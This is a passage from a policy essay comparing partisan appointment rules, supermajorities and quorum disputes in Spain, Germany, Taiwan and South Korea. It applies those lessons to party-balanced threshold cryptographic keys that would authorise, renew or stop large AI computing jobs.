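Each outlet accuses the side its readers dislike, so neither account is very reliable about motives. The conservatives' reported tactic makes sense because two blocs can split four seats but not one. It is less clear what the progressives would gain from waiting, since an election does not change who sits on the council. An election would matter if party leaders outside the council were negotiating the appointments, which is what Preciado objects to.

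### How German parties share a court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down any law. It has 16 judges, in two panels of eight called senates. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, chooses half of them, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the 16 states, chooses the rest. Each judge needs a two-thirds majority to be elected and serves a single 12-year term, so no judge has to please a party to be re-elected.

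By custom the parties take turns naming candidates. For decades the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) took nearly all the turns and occasionally gave a seat to a smaller coalition partner. In recent years the CDU/CSU and SPD have each named three judges per senate, and the Greens and the liberal FDP have each named one. The other parties vote for a candidate they would not have picked and expect the same in return.

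A party can still refuse another party's nominee, as the Christian Democrats did in 2008 when they rejected the SPD's choice, the law professor Horst Dreier, over his published views on embryo research and torture. The SPD kept its turn to nominate and named Andreas Voßkuhle, who later became the court's president. The Lower Saxony Ministry of Justice's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes*, a draft constitutional amendment, credits the two-thirds rule with effectively preventing a politically one-sided court.

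The custom works only while the parties that share the appointments have two-thirds of the votes between them. In the Bundestag elected in February 2025, the CDU/CSU has 208 seats, the SPD 120 and the Greens 85. Together they have 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds if everyone votes. The FDP lost all its seats. Most of the remaining seats belong to the far-right AfD and the Left, and the CDU has a policy of not cooperating with either.

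### The vote of July 2025

On July 11, 2025, the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. The CDU/CSU had nominated Günter Spinner, and the SPD had nominated two law professors, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf and Ann-Katrin Kaufhold. The leaders of both parties, who governed together, had agreed on all three.

Dozens of CDU/CSU members would not vote for Brosius-Gersdorf, mostly because of her legal arguments for liberalizing abortion. The ballot was secret, so their leaders could not compel them. On the morning of the vote, the leaders cited new allegations of plagiarism, which she rejected, and asked the SPD to withdraw her nomination. The coalition took all three elections off the agenda. Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and the SPD nominated a federal judge, Sigrid Emmenegger, in her place. On September 25 the Bundestag elected Emmenegger, Kaufhold and Spinner.

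Germany's delay lasted 11 weeks, compared with five and a half years in Spain. The court kept working because its outgoing judges stay until they are replaced. The CDU/CSU also had little to gain from prolonging the dispute, since doing so held up its own candidate and kept two judges chosen by the SPD on the court.

### Letting the other chamber elect

Seven months earlier, in December 2024, both chambers of parliament had written the Constitutional Court's basic structure into the constitution, including the judges' 12-year terms and their duty to stay until someone replaces them. Governments in Hungary and Poland had brought their constitutional courts under political control partly by changing ordinary laws, and German politicians wanted to make that harder in Germany. They also feared a worse deadlock, in which a hostile party might one day hold a third of the Bundestag and refuse every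 candidate.

An accompanying law created an anti-deadlock mechanism, which a committee report of the Bundestag describes as a way to keep the court working when two-thirds is foreseeably out of reach. It works in stages:

1. If a chamber has not filled a seat within two months, the court itself suggests candidates. This step is older than the 2024 reform, and the chamber may ignore the suggestions.
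2. If three more months pass without an election, the other chamber may elect the judge.
3. The other chamber also needs a two-thirds majority.

Letting the Bundesrat step in overcomes some vetoes but not others. State governments cast the votes in the Bundesrat, so a party that governs no state has no votes there, however many it has in the Bundestag. But a party with a place in many state governments can probably block a candidate in both chambers. The mechanism therefore protects the usual partners from an outsider but does little about disputes among the partners, such as the one in July 2025, when the Bundesrat did not step in.

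The reform also left the two-thirds requirement in ordinary law. In a statement to the Bundestag, Sauer called the fallback sensible but preferred to put both it and the two-thirds rule in the constitution. A future simple majority could still abolish the two-thirds requirement. That might free the court from a permanent blockade, but it could equally help a government that wanted to capture the court.

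### The Venice Commission on vetoes over appointments

The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union. In a 2019 checklist on the relationship between governing majorities and oppositions, the commission explains that blocking a bill leaves the old law in force, while blocking appointments for long enough stops an institution from functioning. It therefore accepts a permanent opposition veto over some legislation but only a temporary one over appointments.

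The checklist does not recommend eliminating deadlock, because a blockage can be a sign that politics needs to change. A good anti-deadlock mechanism should give both sides a reason to settle before it takes effect. According to the checklist, a supermajority rule is useless when the governing parties already have the votes. It may even do harm, because those parties can fill long-term posts alone and, after losing power, use the rule to stop anyone from replacing their appointees. In its *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* of Hungary, where the ruling coalition had a two-thirds majority, the Venice Commission warned that the rule fails if such a coalition doesn't even look for agreement.

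Spain asked the Venice Commission for a more specific judgment, on how to choose the judge-members of its General Council of the Judiciary. The 2024 deal had told the new council to propose a better method, and the council unanimously submitted two incompatible models. In one, judges elect the 12 members directly. In the other, judges elect a pool of 36 candidates, and parliament chooses the 12 from it by a three-fifths majority.

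In October 2025 the Venice Commission accepted only direct election for the judge-members, because a final vote by politicians, even by supermajority, leaves the choice to a political body. It added that judges' associations might act as proxies for the parties. Parliament could still choose the lay members by a supermajority, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission publishes opinion on election of judicial members*. Ara (2025) reported that the Spanish government did not take up the advice on the judge-members.

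### Which side gains from waiting

As in Virginia, parties can negotiate differently when they know what will happen if they don't agree. The table shows who would gain from waiting under each of six arrangements.

| If parliament cannot agree | Who gains from waiting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing members continue with full powers | The party they favor | Spain, 2018–21 |
| Outgoing members continue without the power to appoint | Whoever minds vacancies least | Spain, 2021–24 |
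| The required majority falls | The government, if it can reach the lower number | Spain's abandoned bill of 2020 |
| Another elected chamber chooses | The party that is stronger in that chamber | Germany since 2024 |
| A neutral body chooses | Whichever party expects the body to favor it | Courts that draw district maps |
| A lottery decides | The party with more of its people in the draw | California, which uses one from the start |

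A falling majority, in which the required majority drops after a failed vote, often fails. If the government can reach the lower number by itself, it only has to wait for the first vote to fail, and otherwise the deadlock continues. Montenegro's parliament can elect constitutional judges by three-fifths if it fails to reach two-thirds. The court was still paralyzed for almost six months, unable to decide election appeals, until members of parliament agreed at the sixth attempt, according to Institut Alternativa, a Montenegrin research group. A falling majority might work if the government still needed a small opposition party to reach the lower number, but that depends on the results of the last election.

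Letting members stay on after their terms end is the simplest way to avoid losing a quorum, but the details can be awkward. When Montenegro drafted a law to extend constitutional judges' terms automatically, Human Rights Action (2026) reports, the Venice Commission asked Montenegro to specify how many judges the court needs and what happens if two terms end on the same day. Without a rule for terms that end together, two judges could both claim the one seat that has to stay filled.

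The Venice Commission leans toward giving the choice to a neutral body, because politicians who fail to agree then lose their power over the appointment. In some parliamentary systems that body might be the president. But both sides would have to consider the president neutral, and there were similar doubts about the neutrality of Virginia's court.

A lottery avoids that problem because both parties know the odds. Suppose they stand at −1 and +1 on a political scale, and the fallback is to draw one of their two nominees at random. Each party then has an even chance of an appointee at distance 0 or distance 2 from its own position, an average of 1. A moderate at 0 would be at distance 1 for certain. If the parties' dissatisfaction grows more than proportionately with distance, both should prefer the moderate. If it grows with the square of distance, for example, each party's expected dissatisfaction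 is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 with the draw and 1 with the moderate.

The weakness of a lottery is that each party may nominate its most loyal candidate, because nominees don't have to be acceptable to anyone else. California limits this by letting party leaders strike names from the pool before the draw.

### Moderates, or a division of the seats

Supporters of supermajority requirements expect them to produce appointees whom both sides trust. Skeptics expect party leaders to divide the seats and fill their shares with loyalists. Either outcome is possible, because three-fifths of parliament can approve 20 moderates or ten partisans from each side.

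The skeptics are mostly right about Spain. The parties took ten seats each, and most members have voted in blocs since. Preciado and Perelló are exceptions, and Perelló was the one person the council's members had to choose jointly. Liberties (2026), a civil-liberties network, concludes that the renewal has not reversed the politicization of the judiciary.

German parties also divide the seats among themselves, but each must choose candidates the others won't veto. Other parties blocked Dreier and Brosius-Gersdorf. The Greens also opposed Robert Seegmüller, the CDU/CSU's choice before Spinner. Each time, the party kept its right to nominate and found someone else. Supermajority voting in Germany thus appears to remove candidates whom another party finds intolerable, without forcing the rest to be centrists.

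A candidate can be vetoed without being extreme. Dreier and Brosius-Gersdorf were professors, and opponents could quote their published opinions. A veto may therefore favor people who have written little about disputed questions, and they may turn out to be less moderate than they seemed. Feinstein and Hemel had donation records for US commissioners, but testing this in Germany would require a record of how the judges vote, and the court seldom discloses individual votes.

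The number of seats parties fill at once may explain part of the difference. Spanish leaders negotiated 20 seats together, so each side could accept the other's loyalists in exchange for its own. The Bundestag elects only a few judges at a time and votes on each by name, so parties can reject each candidate separately. The two countries also differ in terms of office and political habits, so this comparison is only suggestive.

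How the parties fill the seats also affects how the body works afterward. Twenty moderates could probably reach 13 votes on most appointments, but ten loyalists from each side would need votes from the opposing bloc every time, so the parties' deadlock in parliament would continue in the council. This would be a reason to elect keyholders one by one, on staggered dates, if approving a computing job takes votes from both parties. The drawback is that elections would be more frequent, and a party could block any of them.

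## Taiwan and South Korea: a quorum set high and a quorum set low

When parties in Spain and Germany could not agree on new members, the old ones stayed. In the Taiwanese and South Korean bodies described here, members leave when their terms end. A dispute over appointments therefore leaves seats empty, and the quorum determines whether the remaining members can act. In Taiwan, legislators raised the Constitutional Court's quorum above the number of justices in office, and the court went more than a year without issuing a judgment. South Korea's broadcasting regulator had almost no quorum requirement, and two presidential appointees ran it without any opposition members.

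### Taiwan's one-third rule

Taiwan's Central Election Commission runs elections and referendums. The premier, whom the president appoints, nominates its nine to eleven members, and the legislature must approve them. Under the law published by the Central Election Commission (2009), no party may supply more than one-third of the members, or three of eleven. If the two largest parties both reach that limit, five of the eleven seats remain for people outside those parties. Members may not take part in party activities while they serve.

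This cap is much stricter than the bare majority a US commission allows one party, but one party can still carry a vote alone. Ordinary meetings require half the members, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes are enough at a meeting of five, and one party may have three members. The cap also gives the opposition no say over who fills the other seats. According to PTS's *Legislature Confirms Six CEC Nominees*, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) once used its majority to approve six nominees while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), stayed away in protest.

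The DPP has since lost that majority. Its candidate, Lai Ching-te, won the presidency in January 2024, but the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together gained control of the legislature. By November 2025 the election commission had only four members, one short of its quorum of five, and Taiwan News reported that it needed seven more. By law, the premier is supposed to nominate successors three months before terms end, but Premier Cho Jung-tai did not send names to the legislature until late December.

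Cho had consulted the opposition first, and a TPP legislator quoted by Focus Taiwan hoped that the government would choose justices the same way. On March 13, 2026, the legislature approved the political scientist Michael You as chair, along with three ordinary members, but rejected three other nominees, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. The Cabinet then refused to appoint the four until the opposition "shows goodwill", according to Taiwan News. Their appointment would have doubled the commission to eight members, enough for it to meet, so the government's refusal kept it from meeting for a few weeks.

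Taiwan News later reported that Cho had agreed to appoint them. You took office on April 27, seven months before local elections. Before then, the remaining members had held informal discussions, and an official had said the delay had already affected election preparations. The commission also put off deciding whether a TPP legislator was eligible for her seat (TVBS News, *Taiwan election body to review Li Chen Hsiu's eligibility*, 2026).

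The legislature rejected three more nominees on July 3 (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet's 3 election official nominees rejected by Legislature* (2026)). One was a serving deputy justice minister, and Taiwan News reported that experts had questioned whether he could be impartial. The commission can do its ordinary work with eight members, but more than two-thirds of all members must attend for a major dispute. If "all members" means all eleven seats, all eight must attend, and any one of them can prevent a decision by being absent.

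### Ten justices required, eight in office

Taiwan's Constitutional Court has up to 15 justices, who serve eight-year terms. The president nominates them, and each needs the votes of at least 57 of the 113 legislators. Seven justices left on October 31, 2024, when their terms ended. President Lai had nominated successors two months earlier, but the legislature changed the court's procedure before it voted on them.

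The old law required two-thirds of the justices in office to take part in a decision and more than half of those in office to agree, so a court of eight needed six participants and five votes. On December 20, the legislature passed an amendment requiring at least ten participants, and at least nine votes to declare a law unconstitutional. Four days later, legislators rejected all seven nominees to the court. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *All Justice Nominees Rejected* blames every party for voting as a bloc, with the KMT opposing all seven nominees, the TPP six and the DPP one.

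With eight justices, the court could dismiss cases but not decide them. The amendment would have favored the legislature even if two more justices had joined. On a court of ten, upholding a law would take six votes and striking one down would take nine, so any two justices could keep a law in force.

The KMT said that the public had lost confidence in the court and that a two-thirds threshold was normal abroad, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It also objected to the court's makeup. Focus Taiwan (2025) notes that all the remaining justices had joined when the DPP controlled both the presidency and the legislature. *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball?* (Kuo, 2026) calls the amendment retaliation. In September 2024 the court had made the death penalty very difficult to impose, and in October it had struck down a law that gave the legislature wide powers to investigate the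 government. The KMT was right that the bench was one-sided, but if it had only wanted more balance, it could have bargained over the nominees without changing the quorum.

The Cabinet asked legislators to reconsider the amendment, but they upheld it on January 10, 2025, by 62 votes to 51 (Taipei Times (2025)). Lai nominated seven other people in March, and the legislature rejected all of them in July.

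A fixed quorum of ten is especially risky in Taiwan because seven or eight of the justices' seats fall vacant about every four years, which is also the length of a legislator's term. Each new legislature can therefore reduce the court to seven or eight justices by refusing every nominee. A president can do the same by nominating nobody. The court issued only one decision on the merits in 2025, and more than 300 cases were waiting, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *The Cost of Government Deadlock*.

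### May a court judge its own quorum rule?

That one decision was on a challenge to the amendment itself, brought by 51 DPP legislators. The court could accept the case because the amendment left the threshold for admitting cases unchanged. But three of the eight justices held that the new quorum bound them and refused to deliberate, which left five, one fewer than even the old rule required.

The five ruled anyway, on December 19, 2025, and declared the amendment invalid. The Taiwan Constitutional Court's *憲法法庭判決 114年憲判字第1號* (2025), the text of the judgment, gets past the quorum in two steps:

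1. A rule whose validity is in dispute cannot govern the case about its validity. To apply the ten-justice quorum, the court would have to assume that it was valid, and with eight justices it could never test that assumption. The old rule therefore applied.
2. Justices who persistently refuse to take part do not count as being in office for that case. The law already leaves out justices who step aside because of a conflict of interest. Without the three absentees, five justices were in office, and four were enough for a quorum.

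The five then struck down the amendment for two reasons. It let politicians stop the court by leaving seats empty, which violated the separation of powers, and the legislature had passed it improperly. The final text appeared on the day of the vote with no written explanation, speeches on the new thresholds took ten minutes, and the chair never put the bill to the vote that the third reading requires.

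The amendment also required the president to nominate replacements within two months, which might have shortened the vacancies. The court struck down that requirement too, because the constitution imposes no such deadline.

The case for letting a court judge its own quorum is that a legislature could otherwise put all its laws beyond review by setting a quorum that it has the power to stop the court from reaching. Taiwan's constitution sets the number of justices but not how many must attend. The five justices inferred that the constitution was meant to protect them from this kind of interference, and pointed out that earlier rules had always set the quorum as a proportion.

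Lawyers for the legislature answered that it may set the court's voting thresholds as long as it does not remove the power of review entirely, and that a higher threshold makes rulings more credible. They regarded the empty seats as a political matter for the president and the legislature to settle. The three absent justices argued that a law is valid until a properly constituted court rules otherwise, and that five justices were not such a court, so the judgment had no legal force.

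The first step of the five justices' argument is much stronger than the second. Someone has to be able to hear a challenge to a quorum rule, and no other court in Taiwan could. But if members who stay away are left out of the total, absence can never defeat a proportional quorum, because any group that attends can exclude everyone else. The old law's requirement of six justices out of eight would then have had little purpose.

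One of the five had the same objection. Kuo recounts that she agreed the amendment was unconstitutional but refused to treat a boycott like a conflict of interest. She would have adapted the amendment's special rule for cases where many justices have to step aside. That rule requires all the remaining justices to attend, so the three absentees could have argued that this requirement was not met either.

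Taiwan's lawyers split as well. A society of constitutional lawyers denounced the ruling, while more than 1,000 academics and lawyers signed a petition supporting it. KMT lawmakers filed a legal complaint against the five justices. By mid-June 2026, the five had issued five more judgments that depend on the same disputed subtraction, according to notices from the Taiwan Constitutional Court.

The ruling may also have made a settlement less urgent for the president. The court functions again with justices his party approved, and a new agreement would add some the opposition likes. He had made no further nominations by early January 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The court still had eight justices that May, when an international review of Taiwan's human rights record raised the matter (JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026)). The opposition shows little sign of relenting either. On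 September 29 it rejected all 27 nominees to the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog (Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026)).

### Two members out of five in South Korea

The Korea Communications Commission regulated broadcasters and appointed the boards that oversee public television. The president chose two of its five members, including the chair, and the National Assembly recommended the other three, one from the president's party and two from the opposition. A full commission therefore gave the president's side a 3–2 majority, much like a US commission with a party cap.

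The commission's law required a majority of the members in office for a decision but did not say how many had to be in office, so when only two members were left, their two votes were enough.

From August 2023 the commission usually had two members or fewer, and both sides contributed to the vacancies. The opposition-controlled Assembly had recommended Choi Min-hee, a former lawmaker, in March 2023, but President Yoon Suk Yeol never appointed her, and she withdrew that November. The opposition then stopped putting forward candidates, and the Assembly did not approve anyone for the seat that belonged to Yoon's party.

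On July 31, 2024, Yoon appointed Lee Jin-sook as chair and Kim Tae-kyu as the second member. The same day, the two chose new board members, without the opposition, for KBS, the national broadcaster, and for the foundation that controls its rival, MBC. The Assembly impeached Lee two days later, largely for making these decisions with only two members. Impeachment suspended her from office, which left the commission unable to act.

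Another quorum rule then threatened to stall Lee's case. South Korea's Constitutional Court needs seven of its nine justices to hear a case, and three were due to leave in October 2024 with no successors in place. Lee complained that she might stay suspended indefinitely. On October 14, while all nine were still in office, the justices unanimously suspended the seven-justice rule. Like Taiwan's court, the Korean court decided whether its own quorum should apply. But it did so while it still had a quorum, so there was no question whether the justices who suspended the rule were a valid court.

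The court, which then had eight justices, split 4–4 on Lee's impeachment on January 23, 2025. Removing her required six votes, so she returned to work. Four justices read the law literally and reasoned that two members were a majority of the two in office. The other four thought that a commission designed for five people with different political backers needed at least three members to deliberate. With only two, the chair's side cannot be outvoted, and any disagreement blocks a decision.

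The tie kept Lee in her job but did not settle whether two-member decisions were lawful, and other courts were more skeptical of them. The Seoul Administrative Court had suspended the appointments to the MBC foundation in August 2024, and the Supreme Court left that suspension in place in March 2025. In November 2025 the administrative court canceled the commission's February 2024 approval of a new controlling shareholder for YTN, a news channel, because only two members had voted on it. The low quorum let the president's appointees act quickly, but it left broadcasters and investors unsure for many months whether the decisions would stand.

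The Assembly tried to raise the quorum. Yoon vetoed a bill in August 2024 that would have required four members, and an acting president vetoed one in March 2025 that would have required three. The dispute ended only after the opposition won the presidency in June 2025, which gave it control of both branches. That September the Assembly abolished the commission. The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission replaced it on October 1, and Lee lost her post.

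The new commission has seven seats. The president chooses two members, his party recommends two and the opposition recommends three. Four members must attend a meeting, so two cannot act alone, and a majority of those present decides. The president's side has four seats, so it can meet without the opposition and carry a decision with three votes. If the opposition controlled the Assembly, it could refuse to approve the two members from the president's party, leaving him with only his own two, too few to meet. The quorum therefore protects the opposition mainly when it controls the Assembly.

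The higher quorum also kept the new commission from meeting for its first few months, because too few members had taken office.

### The same quorums applied to both countries

In both countries, the legislature's majority opposed the president and wanted a high quorum, while the president's side preferred a low one. Self-interest could explain both preferences. If the quorum is a fixed number that the body can't reach without new appointments, the legislature can stop it from acting by refusing them. A low quorum can let the president's existing appointees act alone.

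The table applies several quorums to the two bodies as they stood during the disputes. In Taiwan, eight of the 15 seats were filled, and five justices were willing to sit. In South Korea, two of the five seats were filled, and both members attended.

| Quorum | Taiwan's Constitutional Court | Korea Communications Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of members in office | Five needed, so the court can act | Two needed, so the president's appointees can act |
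| Two-thirds of members in office | Six needed, so three absentees stop it | Two needed, so the president's appointees can act |
| Majority of all seats | Eight needed, so any absentee stops it | Three needed, so it cannot act |
| Two-thirds of all seats | Ten needed, so it cannot act | Four needed, so it cannot act |
| At least one member from each side | No member from the opposition's side, so it cannot act | No opposition member, so it cannot act |

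A quorum based on the members in office can still be met as seats empty, which is an advantage in Taiwan and the problem in South Korea. Requiring a majority of all seats would have stopped the two Korean appointees from acting while allowing all eight Taiwanese justices to sit. But eight is the minimum for a court of 15, so one boycott, illness or resignation would have stopped the court too. In a year when eight terms ended together, the seven remaining justices could not have sat until at least one new justice joined.

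In South Korea, requiring a member from each side would have prevented Lee and Kim from choosing the television boards by themselves. But Yoon could have stopped the commission by refusing to appoint Choi, as he did, and the opposition could have stopped it by recommending nobody, as it later did. Public broadcasters' outgoing board members stay until they are replaced. In 2024, most of those at MBC's foundation had been chosen under the previous president, whose party was now in opposition, so it would have had good reason to keep its seats on the commission empty.

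In Taiwan in 2024, this kind of quorum would have made matters worse. Justices don't represent parties, and the only obvious way to assign them to a side is by who approved them. All eight had been approved under the DPP, so the KMT-led opposition could have halted the court by rejecting nominees, without having to amend the law. Had the rule been adopted earlier, it might have produced a more mixed bench and weakened the KMT's complaint.

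A quorum that requires members from both sides lets either side stop the body from meeting, unless the law also keeps a side from gaining by leaving its own seats empty. One way to do this is to let each side fill its seats directly. Its choice would take office automatically after a fixed period, and the quorum would no longer require members from a side that named nobody. Under that rule, Choi would have joined the Korean commission in 2023 whether or not Yoon signed her appointment. If the opposition had later left its seats empty, the other members could have continued without it.

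Such a rule would not fit Taiwan's court as it stands, because the president and the legislature jointly choose every justice and neither has seats of its own to fill. The rule that the court struck down set a deadline for the president's nominations but none for the legislature's approval, so a president could have nominated on time every two months and the court could still have had only eight justices.

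## Applying party balance to cryptographic keys for AI compute

A party-balance rule built into a threshold key would be harder to evade than one in a statute, and harder to repair. Five Taiwanese justices found a legal argument for ignoring a quorum they could not meet, but keyholders could not ignore a threshold that way. If a chip needs four key shares and only three still exist, it stays locked whatever a court decides, unless somebody can make it accept a different key.

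### How holders share a secret

The standard way to divide a secret key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key as a number in a line or curve and gives each holder one point on it. Two points determine a straight line, so a line suits a key that any two of three holders can use together.

Suppose the secret is 7. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic wraps around at 11, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1.

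1. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x.
2. The dealer works out the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 12, 17 and 22, which become 1, 6 and 0 on the clock.
3. Each holder receives one of these heights as a share.
4. To recover the secret, the first two holders compare shares. The line rises from 1 to 6, so its slope is 5. One step back, at x = 0, its height is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock.

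The first holder alone knows only that the line has height 1 at x = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope produces that height, so a single share doesn't narrow down the secret. To require four holders instead of two, the dealer uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine.

Keyholders should never assemble the full key, because anyone who saw it could later use it alone. With a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts. Dfns, which sells key-management software, presents this as a way to avoid a single point of failure.

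### Any four of six, or two from each party

In a body with three holders from each party, a four-of-six rule treats all the shares alike, but a two-per-party rule needs one more step. The dealer first splits the secret into two random numbers that add up to it. If the secret is 7, party A's number might be 4 and party B's 3. The dealer then shares each party's number among its three holders, any two of whom can recover it. Someone who has only one of the two numbers learns nothing about the secret.

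| | Any 4 of 6 shares | 2 of 3 from each party |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest groups that can act | 15 | 9 |
| One whole party and one defector | Can act | Cannot act |
| Who can block | Any three holders | Any two holders from the same party |
| One share lost | Any four of the other five can act | Both remaining holders on that side must agree |
| Two shares lost, one on each side | All four remaining holders must agree | All four remaining holders must agree |
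| Two shares lost on the same side | All four remaining holders must agree | The key is locked |
| Three shares lost | The key is locked | The key is locked |

The six groups that can act under the four-of-six rule but not the two-per-party rule each consist of one whole party and one member of the other. The argument for the two-per-party rule is that a united party could no longer use the keys by bribing or threatening just one member of the other party.

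Requiring two shares from each party makes the key fragile. Of the 15 ways to lose two of the six shares, six take both from the same party, so two random losses would lock the key 40 percent of the time. But losses would probably cluster by party. Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC together, and the FEC's three Republicans all left within nine months.

More holders would help. If each party has five holders and three of each five must sign, the key stays usable after any two losses, and a party still can't act by winning over one or two people on the other side. The body then has ten members to appoint and ten devices to guard.

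### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for people who study encryption, lost the ability to decrypt the results of its own election in 2025. Its members were electing a seven-person slate to the board through Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts to produce a result.

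When voting closed in November, two trustees supplied their parts of the key, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was now "technically impossible for us to obtain or verify the final outcome". Gutmann (2025) reposted the IACR's statement to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

The statement also explains that the IACR had required all three parts because any two trustees could otherwise have worked together to fix the outcome or read individual votes. This requirement guarded against dishonest trustees but left the election vulnerable to carelessness by any one of them.

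The association voided the election and held another from November 21 to December 20. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result of the new vote. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that the trustees also got clearer written procedures. *WTF*, from the German technology outlet heise, calls the lower threshold a slight weakening of security, which is fair, since two trustees could now collude.

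The IACR could recover because its members could vote again with new keys. If chips accept only one public key for their whole working life, keyholders who lose too many shares have no similar way to recover.

An FEC commissioner has to vote no to block a case, but a keyholder could pretend to have made Yung's mistake and lost a share, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. Under the two-per-party rule, two such claims from one party would make the key permanently unusable. Regular drills in which every holder signs a harmless test message would at least reveal a loss early, while enough shares remained to replace the missing one.

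### When the keyholders do not decide

When chips are locked by default, a deadlock blocks useful jobs, such as finding flaws in hospital software, along with dangerous ones, such as attacking that software. If chips instead run by default, a deadlock leaves the body that holds the keys unable to stop the dangerous jobs.

The better default depends on the jobs. If the holders deadlock over 1,000 jobs, one of which would do serious harm, locking the chips prevents that harm but also blocks 999 useful jobs. This is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit of an average useful job. That seems unlikely for ordinary commercial work but at least plausible for the few largest training runs, where the share of dangerous jobs may also be higher. This is a reason to set the default separately for each class of job, although nobody knows the real share of dangerous jobs in each.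 Disputed jobs may also be more dangerous than average, since the holders would presumably agree about the easy ones.

The default also changes whose support a developer needs. On a 3–3 body that requires four votes for any decision, a developer needs supporters in both parties if the chips start locked. If the chips run by default, three supporters in one party are enough to keep them running.

A loss of quorum would be much more visible if chips stayed locked by default. If a gap as long as the FEC's left the largest computing clusters idle, companies and their investors would immediately press for new members. They might equally press Congress to suspend the approval requirement, which Congress could do faster than confirm six people. Locking chips by default is therefore safer while the law stands, but it creates more pressure to change the law.

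Expiring licences fall between the two defaults, because a run can continue without a new decision, but only until its current licence expires. Suppose a run takes 90 days, each licence lasts a week, and the holders have a 2 percent chance of failing to issue each one. The run needs 13 licences and has a 77 percent chance of finishing without interruption. Thirty-day licences raise the chance to 94 percent, but a run that turned out to be dangerous could continue for almost a month after the holders changed their minds.

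### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A body could require different numbers of votes to start a run and to stop it. Suppose six holders are split 3–3 between two parties, and starting a run takes four votes. If stopping also takes four, the developer needs support from both parties only once, because any three holders can then keep the run going. If stopping takes three, either party can end any run, so approval lasts only as long as both parties support it. If stopping takes two, approval means little, because two holders can halt a run the next day even though they were too few to prevent it from starting.

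The method of stopping the chips limits these choices. Key holders could send a signed stop order, but the cluster's operator could block it by disconnecting the cluster from the network. Expiring licences are more reliable against a hostile operator because the chips stop or slow down unless they receive a new licence.

With such licences, however, holders stop a run by withholding their signatures, so the number needed to stop it depends on the number needed to renew. If r of the six must sign each renewal, any 7 − r can stop the run. When r is four or more, either party's three holders can stop the run alone. When r is three or less, stopping it takes holders from both parties, but either party can renew the licence alone, so a governing party would need an opposition vote to start a run but not to continue it.

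Obstruction is a real risk if three holders are enough to order a stop. One party's holders could halt work at a company that supports the other party, or halt every run until the president gave way on something unrelated. This threat would be stronger than a veto at the FEC, where blocking a case leaves things as they were. A developer can usually restart training from a saved copy, so a short stop mostly wastes time and money, but stopping a model that a hospital or an electricity grid relies on could do harm within minutes.

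Time limits would reduce the damage. Suppose a stop lasts three days unless four of the six holders extend it, and each holder may join one stop a month. If a single holder can call a stop, the six can take turns and keep a cluster idle for 18 days out of 30. If a stop requires two holders, the maximum falls to nine days, and if it requires three, to six. The run also has to resume without another vote, because if resuming requires four votes, three holders can make a three-day stop permanent.

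Automatic resumption requires the chips to have a licence that remains valid after the stop ends, so an operator who already had that licence could disconnect the cluster and ignore the stop. Temporary stops therefore suit cases where the operator is honest but its AI system is misbehaving. Only short licences would work against an operator who means to seize power, and they carry the risk of obstruction.

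### Dismissed members and new shares

A dismissed commissioner immediately loses the vote, but a dismissed keyholder still has a usable share of the key, because the share is only a number and the chips do not check whether its holder is still in office. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the opposition party's keyholders at will, but firing them would not give the president the key. The fired keyholders could also keep signing, unlawfully, until someone canceled their shares.

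The holders can cancel a share by refreshing all the others. They add a second random line whose height is zero at x = 0, which leaves the secret unchanged. In the earlier example, adding 3x turns the shares 1, 6 and 0 into 4, 1 and 9. The first two holders' new shares are 4 and 1, so the slope is −3, and going back one step to x = 0 gives the secret, 7, again. If the first holder has been dismissed and kept the old share, 1, combining it with the second holder's new share, also 1, gives a flat line and the wrong secret, 1.

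However, old shares still work with each other. If four of six holders left together and kept their shares, they could use the key without anyone still in office. Only changing the key prevents this, and the chips would have to accept the new one.

So it matters a great deal who issues new shares, and every candidate for the job gains power from it:

- A central dealer who creates the shares knows the whole secret, at least for a moment, and could keep it. A dealer inside the executive branch could also give the opposition's shares to the president's supporters.
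- The holders can issue new shares among themselves without anyone seeing the secret, but under the four-of-six rule this takes four of them. The same four could leave out the other two. If only three remain, nobody can create a fourth share.
- The chip maker, or an agency with similar access, could install a new public key. This rescues a body that has lost its shares, but anyone who can do it has no need of the keyholders.

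An ordinary commission doesn't face the second difficulty. The president and the Senate can restore the FEC's quorum by appointing two people. If too many key shares had been lost, however, appointing new keyholders would not restore the body's ability to sign.

A delay might be the best compromise. Chips could accept a new key only if it had been publicly announced some weeks earlier and the old holders had not objected by the usual number of votes. The law could also reserve new shares for people confirmed by the Senate. A president who fired three holders would then have to wait, as he would at the FEC, and Congress and the courts would have time to respond. The delay would also slow a legitimate recovery after an accident.

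### Secrecy and speed

Minority commissioners who can't block a decision can still dissent in public and alert Congress, but minority keyholders would often have to stay silent because a company's training plan is a trade secret and a military job may be classified. FEC members are similarly barred from discussing pending complaints.

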